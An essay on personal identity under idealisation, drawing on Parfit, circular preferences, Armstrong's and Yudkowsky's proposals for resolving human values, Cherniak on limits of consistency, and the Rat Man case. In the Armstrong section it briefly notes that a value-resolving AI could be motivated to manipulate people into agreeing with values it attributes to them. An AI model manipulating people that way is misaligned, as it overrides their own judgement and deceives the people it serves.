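# Would a fully idealised human mind still be human, and still be the same person?

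## The question and the ideas it rests on

Moral philosophers often ask what a person would want if she were better placed to decide, for instance if she knew all the facts or had no contradictory beliefs. Idealisation is changing a mind, in reality or in imagination, to remove ignorance, error, inconsistency or unwanted traits. The resulting version of the person is her idealised self.

Anna, a schoolteacher, is thinking of giving up her job to run a small farm. Idealisation would give her facts she lacks, such as that the soil is poor and the nearest doctor is an hour away. It would remove contradictions, like the one between her belief that killing animals for food is wrong and her plan to sell lambs to the butcher. It would give her a vivid understanding of things she knows only as information, such as having to get up at five every morning in February. It would also take away traits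 she disowns, like the temper that has embarrassed her since childhood.

Several theories give special weight to the wishes of such a version. Ideal advisor theories hold that what is good for Anna is what a fully informed and rational version of her would tell her to want. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an artificial intelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). These wishes are supposed to carry weight because they are, in some sense, Anna's own or humanity's own. If the idealised self were somebody else, or no longer human, that reason would need to be re-examined.

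How far the process goes matters. The best-known model of an endpoint, where further reflection would change nothing, is reflective equilibrium, which the political philosopher John Rawls proposed as a method for ethics. In *Reflective equilibrium*, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe how people start from their initial views, try to systematise them in a theory or a few principles, and then adjust views and theory to each other until the two agree. Anna could give up the butcher or her principle about animals. In a narrow equilibrium, she would only smooth out irregularities in the judgements she started with. In a wide one, she would consider every principle that might plausibly fit her judgements, along with all the relevant arguments, and could revise anything.

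Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the wide version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that it allows for outright moral conversion, such as a reader of Marx or Nietzsche might undergo. Rawls also accepted that a person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of her reflection may affect where she ends up. So Anna could end up far from her present opinions, and she may have several possible endpoints.

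### Two questions and three senses of "human"

Whether the being at the end would be Anna is a separate question from whether it would be human. After a winter on her cousin's farm, Anna is better informed and less sentimental about lambs, but she is still Anna and still human. If she could survive her death as a ghost, the ghost would be Anna but not a human animal. If she died and her wiser twin sister took over the farm, the sister would be human but not Anna. If an angel took Anna's shape and her place, it would be neither Anna nor human.

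In these examples, "human" means a human animal. But the ghost might have a fully human mind, so we need to distinguish these two senses of the word before we can say whether Anna would still be human after idealisation.

In biology, being human means belonging to a species, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* shows why no inner trait can settle who belongs. Evolution depends on variation, so any trait that all members share today may be missing in some member tomorrow. People born without legs or without the capacity for language are still biologically human. Membership depends on descent, or more exactly on a place in the network of sexual reproduction that holds the species together. The philosopher of biology David Hull thought that even an organism built by scientists might qualify if it had offspring with ordinary humans. By this standard, Anna remains human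 as long as her living body does, however strange her opinions become, because idealisation doesn't change her descent.

In a different sense, being human means having the kind of mind that humans typically have. Typical adults feel pain and emotion, perceive and reason. Biology is little help in completing this list, since evolutionary theory does not single out any one condition of a species as normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the reasons for privileging certain features may have to come from elsewhere, for instance from how people understand themselves as participants in a form of life. Someone looking at Anna's life from within might mention that she forgets things, learns by trying, wants things she cannot have together, and is sometimes surprised by what she feels. Idealisation removes much of this, so the idealised self could by degrees stop being human in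 this sense while keeping its human ancestry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "posthuman" for a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human can reach.

Some philosophers would see little to regret in such a change. Thomas Aquinas counted humans among the rational substances, a kind that also includes angels and God, and Kant wrote mostly of "rational beings", of which humans are one example. If reason is what makes a human life worth a philosopher's attention, Anna has more of what matters once her contradictions are gone, even if her old friends find her hard to recognise.

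Finally, "human" can be a word of praise. People call a torturer inhuman without doubting his species, and they call a kind official humane. Aristotle held a related view, that the fully developed form of a human being was also the form humans ought to achieve. In this sense, idealisation may well make Anna more human. If it replaced her temper with inexhaustible patience, she would be more humane, but her mind would be less like any that humans actually have. Many arguments about whether perfected people would "still be human" probably confuse these two judgements.

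### Being the same individual and being alike

"The same person" is ambiguous too. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) explains the ambiguity with billiard balls. Two white balls may be qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If Parfit paints one of them red, it is no longer exactly like its earlier self, but it is numerically identical to it, meaning that it is one and the same ball.

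When friends say that a man is "no longer the same person" since his accident, they mean that his character has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that this remark assumes he survived, because he must still exist to have changed. Similarly, Parfit could expect marriage to make him a different person and still expect to exist afterwards.

So everyone can agree that the idealised Anna would be a different person in the loose sense. They disagree about whether Anna would still exist, and the size of the change does not settle that. A butterfly is the same organism that was once an egg, a caterpillar and a chrysalis. Parfit contrasts this with an artist who paints a self-portrait and then reworks the canvas into a portrait of his father. The two portraits resemble each other more than the caterpillar resembles the butterfly, yet the artist has destroyed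 one painting and made another. Different kinds of thing can survive different kinds of change, so we need an account of what keeps a person in existence to decide whether an idealised person is more like the butterfly or the portrait.

### What each account of persistence implies

Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century look for the answer in psychology. They follow John Locke, who tied a person's identity to consciousness of her past, which most readers take to mean memory. Thomas Reid objected with the example of an old general who remembers capturing an enemy standard as a young officer. The officer remembered stealing apples as a boy, but the general has forgotten it. On Locke's view, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. That is impossible, because identity is transitive: if A is B and B is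 C, then A is C.

Parfit repairs the view with two definitions. Psychological connectedness consists of direct psychological connections between a person at two times, such as a memory of an earlier experience, an intention that she later carries out, or a belief, desire or character trait that she keeps. Connectedness comes in degrees. It is strong if the number of direct connections over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Unlike strong connectedness, continuity is transitive, so it can serve as a criterion of identity. On Parfit's Psychological Criterion, a later person is the same as an earlier one if and only if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched into two or more people.

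This permits a great deal of change, provided it is gradual. Suppose that each day Anna loses one in a thousand of the memories, beliefs, desires and traits she woke up with, and acquires others. She keeps 99.9 per cent from one day to the next, far above Parfit's threshold. After ten years she has 0.999 to the power 3,650, or about 2.6 per cent, of the original set left, and after twenty years less than a tenth of one per cent. The chain of daily connections is unbroken, so on the Psychological Criterion she is still Anna, even though she has almost nothing left of the mind she started with. A slow idealisation could therefore replace nearly everything in her mind and preserve her identity, while the same replacement in a single night would break the chain.

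How the change comes about may also matter. Parfit distinguishes a narrow version of the criterion, which requires the normal causes of psychological continuity, from wider versions that accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all. On the narrow version, a person's character can change radically and still be continuous if the person brings about the change deliberately, or if it comes with age or as a natural response to experience. Continuity of character fails if the change is radical, unwanted and caused by direct tampering with the brain. Two possible future versions of Anna with the same perfect temper could therefore differ in their claim to be her, if one had worked on it for years and the other had woken up with it after an operation she never wanted.

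On the biological account, people like Anna are human organisms, and she persists for as long as the organism does. This account has the advantage of explaining how Anna could once have been a fetus, with little or no psychology, and could one day be in a vegetative state. It also makes the question about idealisation easy to answer. If the living animal is still there, so is Anna, however much her opinions have changed.

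The standard objection to the biological account is a thought experiment. Surgeons move the cerebrum of a man called Alfred, with his memories and values, into Bill's head, and keep Alfred's own body alive. Most people feel that Alfred has gone with his cerebrum, but the biological account implies that he has stayed behind without a mind. Defenders usually grant that this is awkward, but answer that rival accounts have a worse problem. If Anna is not the animal in her chair, and that animal has a working brain, there seem to be two thinkers in the chair.

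*Personal Identity Theory*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on bioethics, takes seriously both the biological account and a mind-based one, on which a person lasts as long as she has the capacity for conscious experience of any kind. The bioethicist Walter Glannon had suggested that altering the parts of the brain that support mental life could change who someone is. The chapter argues that this suggestion fails on either account, because the animal and its capacity for consciousness both survive. It adds that the suggestion looks doubtful even if personhood is essential to us, since the improved person would presumably remember her earlier life and keep most of her attitudes and intentions.

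That last step works for the chapter's examples, a woman who wants to become an accomplished writer and an athlete in training. It is less secure for a complete idealisation, whose purpose may be to reconsider most of Anna's attitudes. Someone who thinks that persons are essentially psychological beings could accept the chapter's whole account of the athlete and still worry about whether Anna would remain the same person.

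The narrative account starts from a different question. In *The Constitution of Selves*, Schechtman (2018) observes that an amnesia victim and a confused adolescent may both ask "Who am I?" but mean different things. The victim wants to know which past individual he is, while the adolescent wants to know which beliefs, values and actions are truly hers. Schechtman's answer to the adolescent is that an action or trait belongs to a person if it fits properly into the story by which she makes sense of her life.

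For Anna, this means that her idealised self is hers to the extent that she can tell how she got there: why she gave up the lambs, what she learned from the cold mornings, and how she learned to hold her tongue. A change that arrives without reasons fits the story badly, even when she welcomes the result. One well-known difficulty is that people tell false stories about themselves, and if other facts must correct the story, identity may depend on those facts instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) raises the more basic objection that a story of one life presupposes that one individual lived it, so narrative identity depends on numerical identity and cannot replace it. The narrative account is better understood as a view about how much of Anna's character survives in a form she can accept as her own, once some other account has established that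 she still exists.

### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit came to think that the yes-or-no question of identity deserves less attention than it gets. Part of his case is a thought experiment in which each half of a person's brain is transplanted into a different body, and both operations succeed. Both people remember the original life, share its plans and have its character. They cannot both be the original person, because they are two people and she was one, and there is no reason to pick either. So on the Psychological Criterion she has ceased to exist. But if only one operation had worked, she would have survived, and it is hard to believe that a second success could be as bad as death. What she had reason to care about seems to continue in both people, even though neither is identical to her.

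Parfit makes a different argument, which bears more directly on idealisation, in his 1995 essay *The Unimportance of Identity*. He imagines a range of operations, from one in which surgeons change nothing to one in which they destroy his body and replace it with a replica of Greta Garbo. Along the range, the resulting person is less and less like him in body and mind. That person is Parfit at the near end and someone else at the far end, but it is hard to believe that replacing a few more cells somewhere in the middle makes the difference. Parfit concludes that, unless people have indivisible souls, the question of whether the resulting person is him has no answer in some of the middle cases. Our knowledge is not incomplete when we cannot answer it, because we know what will happen to the body and the mind and have only to choose how to describe it.

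One could build the same range with the ideal Anna at the far end instead of Garbo, and the cases in the middle would be just as unclear.

From there Parfit argues that identity cannot be what matters in survival. He holds that a person's identity over time just consists in facts about physical and psychological continuity, and that when one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter in themselves. The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that the facts about continuity may matter because they add up to a person's survival. Parfit replies with the case of a patient whose heart still beats but who will never regain consciousness. He argues that if the heartbeat has no value in itself, the fact that it entitles us to call the patient alive does not give it any, and that to think otherwise is to treat language as more important than reality.

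Johnston also objects that the argument proves too much. If everything consists in facts about particles, and those facts do not matter in themselves, then nothing matters. Parfit replies that he means a closer relation than the one between particles and everything else. Anyone who knew all about the continuities and understood the concept of a person could work out who was who, but someone who knew how the particles in Anna's body move and understood the relevant concepts could not work out everything important about her. This seems to answer the charge of nihilism, but it does not force Johnston to give up the thought that a person's survival is worth something in itself. Readers who share that thought will still want a verdict about Anna.

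Those who follow Parfit hold that most of what matters is continuity and connectedness, and he considers connectedness more important. The unbroken chain in the arithmetic above makes the idealised Anna the same person after ten years, but the 2.6 per cent is a better guide to how much of her present self Anna has reason to see in that woman. Defenders of the biological account can agree with some of this, since they may hold that Anna is the animal and that her reasons for concern depend on her psychology.

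### An idealised self imagined, and one that someone becomes

The discussion of persistence so far assumes that Anna actually changes, but many theories don't require this. In these theories, a philosopher imagines an ideal advisor and consults it, while Anna stays as she is. She doesn't become the advisor over time, so something other than continuity over time has to explain why the advisor counts as a version of her and not just as a wise stranger.

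The nearest standard problem in philosophy is trans-world identity, the problem of which individuals in merely possible situations are the same as individuals in the actual world. *Personal Identity Theory* asks whether a copy of a book printed on one stock of paper could have been that same copy if it had been printed on different paper, and whether you could have come from a different sperm and egg. If origin is what counts, an imagined woman who grew from the same fertilised egg as Anna is Anna, no matter what she wants or what she is like.

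Being the same individual as Anna is too weak a requirement for an imagined adviser. An Anna raised by strangers on another continent, who had never cared about teaching, lambs or farms, would still be the same individual, but nobody would ask her what the actual Anna should do. A theory that bases advice on an imagined self must therefore also start from the beliefs and desires Anna really has, and explain why each imagined change corrects them rather than replacing them.

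The possibility of several equilibria raises different problems when idealisation is imagined and when it actually happens. If Anna could reason her way either to vegetarianism or to eating meat with a clear conscience, both imagined women can be versions of her, just as she might have become a doctor or a sailor. The theorist then has two advisors who disagree, and the fact that both are Anna doesn't settle whose advice she should take. If Anna actually went through the process, she would reach at most one of these states, perhaps because of which book she happened to read first. She would then have to live with the result, if the resulting person was still Anna.

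## Repairing a person's circular preferences

Circular preferences are about the simplest way for a person to have several possible endpoints. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives the example of Francene, who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York.

Circular preferences can cost a person money. Suppose Francene has a ticket to Los Angeles, and a travel agent knows her tastes. She prefers San Francisco to Los Angeles, so she pays the agent ten dollars to swap. She prefers New York to San Francisco, so she pays another ten. She also prefers Los Angeles to New York, so she pays ten more to swap again. She now has her original ticket and thirty dollars less, even though she preferred each new ticket to the one she gave up. Nothing in her preferences would stop her from repeating the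 cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Donald Davidson doubted that anybody could be like this. He could not clearly say what should convince us that someone preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, because he thought we can make sense of a preference only against a background of coherent attitudes. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, replies that people often speak and act in ways that inconsistent preferences explain best. It is easy to imagine how Francene came by hers. She has never made all three comparisons at once, and she thinks of theatres when she compares New York with San Francisco, of the sea air when she compares San Francisco with Los Angeles, and of her brother in Los Angeles when she compares it with New York.

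Carlsmith supposes that if Francene thought about the money she could lose, she would settle on New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third. That keeps two of her preferences and reverses one. But reversing either of the other two instead would remove the circle just as well. The table shows the three repairs, with an invented figure for how strongly she holds each preference.

| Preference she reverses | Strength | New order |
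|---|---|---|
| New York over San Francisco | 5 | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles | 3 | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco |
| Los Angeles over New York | 1 | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |

Each city comes first in one of the new rankings and last in another. The other three possible rankings would require her to reverse two preferences. Becoming indifferent between two of the cities is not enough. If Francene no longer cared whether she went to Los Angeles or New York, the agent could still charge her twenty dollars to trade a Los Angeles ticket for a New York one by way of the third city, then swap the tickets back for nothing and begin again.

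If only the number of changes counts, the three repairs are equally good. If strength counts too, the best repair is to give up the weakest preference, Los Angeles over New York, which has a strength of 1. This gives Carlsmith's order. The strengths measure how reluctant Francene is to give up each preference. They can't be distances on a single scale of how much she likes each city, because New York would then be 8 points above Los Angeles and there would be no circle to repair.

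Now suppose Francene is glad that she prefers Los Angeles to New York, because she wants to be someone who puts her brother before the theatre. If this wish raises the penalty for giving up that preference by 4, to 5, the repair with the smallest penalty is now to give up her preference for San Francisco over Los Angeles, which has a penalty of 3. Los Angeles moves from last place to first, although her feelings about the three cities haven't changed. Any increase greater than 2 would have had the same effect.

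Carlsmith asks why a desire about desires should have any special authority over other desires, since it is just a desire itself. He also asks why consistency should be able to eliminate other values altogether, when it could be one value among many. He thinks there is more to say in favour of consistency, but leaves it for another occasion. The money pump does give Francene a reason she can accept, because whatever else she wants, she probably wants the thirty dollars too, though the reason is fairly weak if nobody ever offers her the swaps.

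### Ten circles and 59,049 repairs

None of these repairs puts Francene's survival in doubt. She would change her mind about one pair of cities and keep her memories, her plans and her relationship with her brother. The problem is that there are three possible repairs, and that number grows quickly as the options increase.

Suppose Francene has ten circles of this kind, about unrelated matters such as holidays, composers and breakfasts. That makes 30 preferences. Each circle has three smallest repairs, and her choice in one does not restrict her choice in another, so the whole set has 3 to the power 10, or 59,049, smallest repairs.

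Each repair reverses ten of Francene's 30 preferences and keeps the other 20. Two repairs that reverse different preferences in the same circle agree only on the third, so if they differ in all ten circles, they have just 10 preferences in common. The two resulting women then resemble Francene more than they resemble each other. This is true of most pairs, because any given repair shares fewer than 20 preferences with 46,464 of the 59,049 possible repairs, or nearly four-fifths.

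Suppose that two of these women exist at once, perhaps because someone has copied Francene and repaired the copies differently. Identity is transitive, so if both were identical to Francene, they would be identical to each other. They are not, since one could be in New York while the other is in Los Angeles. Both could still resemble her, because resemblance is not transitive, and two daughters can take after their mother without looking like each other. Each woman has kept the same number of Francene's preferences, so, as in Parfit's case of the divided brain, there is no good reason to pick one as the original.

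If only one repair takes place, this obstacle disappears, and Francene plausibly survives, whichever repair it is. But anyone who gives authority to her consistent self still has to specify which possible self they mean. A vote among the possible selves would not settle this. Exactly one-third of the repairs reverse any given preference, so if all 59,049 possible Francenes voted on the 30 questions, each of her original preferences would win by two to one, and the result would be the same circular preferences she started with.

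The strengths of her preferences would help in choosing a repair. If the three preferences in every circle have strengths of 5, 3 and 1, a single repair requires the least change, altering preferences with a total strength of 10. Ten other repairs have a total of only 12, however, so a modest change in how she feels about one matter could make one of them rank first, and the result would be a different woman.

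### Armstrong's adequate resolution

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, proposes a method that systematically uses such strengths. He wants an AI to turn one person's contradictory values into a consistent set of goals that it can pursue on the person's behalf.

Armstrong's main example is a man who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. The AI first estimates how strongly the man holds each value, which Armstrong calls the value's weight, from evidence such as how often he gives in and how ashamed he is afterwards. It also estimates how far each value counts for or against a particular good, which Armstrong calls the value's endorsement of that good. To score a way of life, the AI multiplies each value's weight by its endorsement of each good and by the amount of that good the way of life provides, then adds up the results.

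For example, suppose liking bacon has a weight of 0.5, wanting to be slim has a weight of 0.7, and both endorsements are 1. Eating bacon every day provides all of the pleasure and none of the slimness, so it scores 0.5. Never eating it does the reverse and scores 0.7. If eating it on Sundays provides 0.6 of the pleasure and 0.8 of the slimness, it scores 0.3 plus 0.56, or 0.86, and the AI would choose it. The man keeps both desires, but the AI now treats them as a trade-off instead of a contradiction. Francene's circle would disappear in a similar way if the AI scored each city for theatres, sea air and family, because cities with different scores can always be ranked.

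Under Armstrong's refinements, if the man says he isn't worried about his weight, slimness counts for less, but its importance cannot fall below zero because he has no wish to be fat. Values may also endorse or oppose other values, as when someone thinks short-term desires should count for less. Since values can refer to each other in circles, Armstrong considers them in every possible order, lets the earlier ones in each order adjust the later ones, and averages the results. A desire about desires therefore has no automatic veto, and its influence depends on its strength. This partly answers Carlsmith's complaint.

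The method runs into more trouble when the man has no opinion yet. He has never thought about liposuction, which would let him have both the bacon and the figure. He will oppose it if he first hears that lazy people can use it to cheat, and favour it if he first hears that efficient people can use it to optimise. Armstrong's AI would predict the man's opinion in many possible futures and use the average. It would count only futures in which he thinks about the matter and forms his values without undue influence from the AI. Armstrong says defining these futures is a critical problem he has yet to solve.

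The averaged values are consistent, but they may not belong to anyone the man could become. If he is equally likely to end up firmly for something or indifferent to it, the AI gives it a middling weight, which he will not give it in either future. Armstrong points out that people may want to agree with the values an AI attributes to them, which gives the AI a motive to manipulate them into agreeing. Some people would reject the AI's answer on principle, because they dislike being told what they want.

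Armstrong thinks people have tried to resolve human values too elegantly, and have ended up with theories like hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain and ignores most of what people care about. He would settle for an adequate resolution. It must not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and any value she holds strongly must strongly influence the result unless her other values strongly oppose it. He warns that giving more weight to philosophical consistency, or to procedures like CEV, makes the result more elegant but increases the risk of losing key parts of what the person values.

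This seems the right priority for someone who wants the idealised self to remain recognisable, but it does not produce a unique answer. Suppose that an adequate repair of Francene's ten circles must never reverse the strongest preference in a circle. This rules out more than 98 per cent of the smallest repairs, but it leaves two options in each circle, so 1,024 repairs remain.

### When coherence costs a central value

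Francene can give up any one of her holiday preferences without losing much. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wonders whether some conflicts between human values are harder to repair. In *Superintelligence odds and ends I* (Häggström, 2014), a follow-up to his review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he grants that one can always modify a set of values until it is coherent, but he worries that this may mean sacrificing some of the most central ones, in which case CEV would be in trouble.

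Häggström offers a possible example. In one future, all humans lie in bed on life support, with no contact with each other, while electrodes give them the most pleasurable experiences their brains can have. Nearly everyone would reject this future, and he thinks this is because it leaves people with nothing to strive for. So we want a future, F1, with something to strive for, which means that something is missing. F2 is just like F1 except that people have the missing thing. F2 must be better, since otherwise the thing wasn't worth striving for. If F2 still has something worth striving for, there is an F3 that is better again. If the series soon leads to the beds and electrodes, or to something equally pointless, no future is good enough for us.

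These preferences form a circle like Francene's, but with much more at stake. Every step looks like an improvement, yet people would gladly leave the end point to return to the start. We could break the circle in three ways, each harder to accept than a change of holiday plans: accept the electrodes, deny that it is better to have the things we strive for, or stop partway and refuse further improvements.

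A reader replied to Häggström that the problem might be avoided if what is good for people is a whole sequence of thinking about their goals, looking for ways to reach them, meeting and overcoming unexpected obstacles, and reflecting on how they have grown. In that case F2 is not automatically better than F1. If Anna wants to build a barn, a world where she finds it already standing lacks something she would have had by building it. The reader conceded that a more complicated theory of the good would be harder to put into an AI.

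The reply seems to work against this example, because the step from F1 to F2 counts only what people have and ignores how they came to have it. The apparent contradiction in human values probably came from describing them too crudely. Häggström doesn't know how serious the problem is, and his more general worry remains, because there may be some other conflict that no better description would remove. In that case, the coherent person would lack something that the original person cared about deeply. Her friends would have better grounds for calling her a different person than if she had only reversed ten preferences about breakfast and composers.

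### Whether anyone could be fully consistent

Anyone who writes down Francene's three preferences can see the circle, but a complete idealisation would also have to find contradictions among beliefs that nobody has ever compared. Circular preferences and contradictory beliefs are different failings, though Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022) show in *Abstract rationality* that logical conditions on attitudes correspond formally to standard requirements of rationality, including the ban on circular preferences.

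A truth table is the textbook way to test beliefs for consistency. It has one line for each combination of truth and falsehood among the statements from which the beliefs are built. Two independent statements need four lines, and each further statement doubles the number. The beliefs are consistent if they are all true on at least one line.

In his 1986 book, also called *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak calculated how far this method could go. He sets out the steps in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (Cherniak, 1988). He imagines an ideal computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 3 × 10²³ lines a second. In twenty billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. Checking 138 independent statements requires 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, so the computer would not have finished. With the current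 estimate of 13.8 billion years, even 137 statements would be too many. By Cherniak's rough count, a human mind contains about three million items, including two million memories of particular events.

The figure of 138 depends on a crude method. Programs that search more cleverly can deal with many sets of thousands of statements, and even a long list of preferences is easy to check for circles. A mind with only true beliefs would not need to check them, because truths cannot contradict each other. But no known method is quick for every set of beliefs, and Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can decide every case for statements involving "all" and "some". A person with false beliefs therefore has no guaranteed way to find all her contradictions, however clever she becomes. Cherniak thought that even a creature with the resources of a galaxy would face limits of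 this kind.

Human memory adds further limits. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak 1983) uses psychology's standard distinction between a large long-term memory and a short-term memory that holds about six items. People can compare beliefs or draw conclusions from them only when the beliefs are in short-term memory together. They find things in long-term memory by searching the relevant part of it, and they tend to miss connections between parts. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that a clear spot means the bacteria are not growing. They didn't consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. They seem to have stored the first fact with practical knowledge about contaminated dishes, and the second with theory.

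Cherniak explains circular preferences in the same way. Francene's three comparisons come up on different occasions, and she doesn't have them all in mind at once. She could repair any circle that someone pointed out to her and still have an ordinary human mind. But to be sure of never having another, she would need to keep everything she wants and believes in mind at once, which no human memory can do. A fully consistent Francene would therefore not be human in the sense that concerns the typical human mind, though she would have the same ancestors as before.

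It might not be rational for her to try, either. Cherniak distinguishes ideal consistency, which requires a person to eliminate every inconsistency, from minimal consistency, which requires her to eliminate some of them. He argues that someone with human abilities and ordinary desires would be irrational to aim at the ideal, because she usually has better things to do. If Francene spent her holiday searching her beliefs for contradictions, she would have very little time to enjoy whichever of the three cities she chose.

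A person still needs some minimal consistency to have a mind that anyone could idealise. If she tolerated contradictions without limit, we could not predict anything from her beliefs, because she might always act on the opposite belief, and there would be little point in saying she had beliefs. Simon Evnine sets a firmer lower limit in *The Universality of Logic*, arguing against Cherniak that every rational creature must have certain logical abilities. It does not follow from either view that more consistency always makes a person more rational.

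### The author who expects to be wrong

A well-known puzzle suggests that a person can be rational while holding beliefs she knows to be inconsistent. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes an author who believes every statement in his book but admits in the preface that some are bound to be false. The statements and the admission cannot all be true, yet the author seems entirely reasonable. Makinson concludes that he is "being rational though inconsistent".

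Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, and the author has checked each one well enough to be 99 per cent sure of it. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5 per cent, so he has very good grounds for saying in the preface that the book contains an error, even though he has excellent grounds for every claim in it.

Cherniak replies that the size of the set of claims makes the difference. Someone who made a single claim and added that it was false would be contradicting himself, and so would someone who made two claims and added that one of them was false. The admission becomes reasonable when it covers a very large set, such as everything a person believes. Such a set is very likely to contain contradictions already, so he loses little by adding one more. This explains why the paradox seems less troubling for real people than for the perfect reasoners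 of philosophy. It is less helpful for the book, whose 300 claims may have been consistent until its author wrote the preface.

Makinson returned to the puzzle nearly fifty years later in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012), where he questions the rule that anyone who accepts two conclusions separately may also accept them together. The rule is unreliable when the conclusions are uncertain, because each added conclusion increases the risk of error. The author in the puzzle can then believe each of his claims without believing that they are all true. Makinson still regards the author's beliefs as inconsistent, and looks for criteria for when it is reasonable to keep an inconsistent set.

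An idealisation that required consistency would have to withdraw either the preface or one of the author's 300 claims. That makes 301 smallest repairs, even more than Francene had for a single circle. Each claim is 99 per cent likely to be true, and he has no reason to withdraw one rather than another. Withdrawing the preface would make him consistent by making him forget that he is fallible, which few people have in mind when they imagine a better version of themselves.

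Some philosophers would avoid the choice by replacing beliefs with degrees of confidence. The author can be 99 per cent sure of each claim and 95 per cent sure that at least one is false without contradicting himself. This may be the best reply for an ideal reasoner, but it would be hard for the author to carry out. Unless his claims are unrelated, a complete description of his confidence may need a separate number for almost every combination of truth and falsehood, and 300 claims have 2 to the power 300 combinations. A table of these numbers would be far longer than the one that was too long for Cherniak's computer.

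## Freud's ambivalent patient: whether a divided mind should be made whole

Ernst Lanzer, a Viennese lawyer who consulted Sigmund Freud on 1 October 1907, had two conflicting feelings about his father and acknowledged only one of them. He therefore could not have stated his inconsistency, unlike the preface writer, who can state his in one sentence.

Lanzer had suffered from obsessions since childhood, and they had become much worse over the previous four years. The encyclopedia entry *'Notes Upon a Case of Obsessional Neurosis' (Rat Man)* describes how he imagined fatal injuries to his girlfriend, and even to his father, who was already dead. He felt impulses to cut his own throat with a razor, and he obeyed private prohibitions about trivial things. Freud's readers know him as the Rat Man because his worst obsession concerned a rat torture that an army officer had described to him.

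Freud's explanation was that Lanzer both loved and violently hated his father, and had repressed the hatred as a child. The two feelings therefore never mixed, and kept pulling him in opposite directions. He would do something and then undo it. On the day his girlfriend was leaving a holiday resort, he moved a stone off the road in case her carriage hit it, decided this was absurd, and went back to put the stone in the road again.

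Lanzer remembered his hostile thoughts but had cut them off from the wishes behind them, so when he imagined harm coming to his father, he insisted this was only a "train of thought". His anger came out against other people, including Freud, and against himself. Freud reported a complete cure after about eleven months, a claim the encyclopedia entry treats with some suspicion.

Anyone who wanted to idealise Lanzer would have to decide what to do about the hatred.

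### Frankfurt's cure for ambivalence

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt called ambivalence a disease of the will. He starts from the fact that people sometimes experience a desire as not really their own. A woman who has given up smoking may still crave a cigarette, but she sides with her wish to stay healthy and wants the craving to have no influence on what she does. Frankfurt says that she identifies with one desire and dissociates herself from the other. The craving remains, but the conflict is now between her and the craving rather than between two parts of her. He calls this state wholeheartedness, and compares reaching it to a body healing itself. An ambivalent person has sided with neither desire, or with both.

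In his later work Frankfurt added that some commitments make a person who she is. A mother may find it unthinkable to abandon her child. Unlike someone with a phobia, she endorses this inability, and she could not bring herself to try to change it. Frankfurt thinks such willing inabilities form a person's essence as an individual. Someone with two that conflict will have to betray herself whichever she acts on, so a self can stay whole only if its central concerns agree. On this view, making Lanzer wholehearted would complete his identity rather than threaten it.

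The philosopher David Velleman disagrees in *Identification and Identity*, a 2001 essay reprinted in *Self to Self* (Velleman, 2020). He argues that Lanzer fell ill from something very like Frankfurt's cure. When Lanzer first told Freud about the rats, he broke off to say that he found such thoughts entirely foreign and repugnant. Another time he spoke of a crime that he clearly remembered committing, though he did not recognise himself as the person who did it. He was already treating his hatred as something outside himself. Velleman thinks he should have accepted it as part of himself, and accepted that he was ambivalent about his father.

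One could reply that Frankfurt never recommended repression. Lanzer hid his hatred from himself, whereas Frankfurt would have him acknowledge it and refuse to side with it. Velleman concedes the difference but doubts that Frankfurt's approach would have been much healthier. He argues, more from common sense than from Freud, that anger at someone we love changes if we let it mix with our other feelings about that person, but stays the same and keeps breaking out if we keep it separate.

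Velleman also suspects that wholeheartedness attracts us because we are afraid that our anger could destroy our love, and it would be comforting to believe that love belongs to our nature and anger does not. He compares this to Jean-Paul Sartre's café waiter, whose movements are a little too precise because he is playing at being only a waiter. Similarly, a son frightened by his own anger can pretend that his love for his father is all there is to him.

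One patient is not much evidence about disowning desires in general, and Lanzer is an awkward test of conscious rejection because he rejected his hatred of his father by misunderstanding himself. The ex-smoker fits Frankfurt's view better, since it is hard to see what she would gain by welcoming her craving as part of who she is. The difference may be that she learns nothing she needs to know about cigarettes from her craving. But if Lanzer's father had humiliated him, his hatred would contain a correct judgement about how he had been treated, and he might lose that judgement by disowning the hatred.

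Lippitt (2015), in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, argues that an important kind of forgiveness is inherently ambivalent, which makes it hard to reconcile with an ideal of wholeheartedness. A woman who forgives her brother for selling their mother's house may still resent the sale every time she drives past, and it would be odd to tell her that she hasn't forgiven him. Davenport (2015), in *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, replies that such criticism misses the best version of Frankfurt's view, which he finds in Frankfurt's earlier work. He admits, though, that Frankfurt is unclear about how wholeheartedness differs from repression.

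### Agamemnon's sequel

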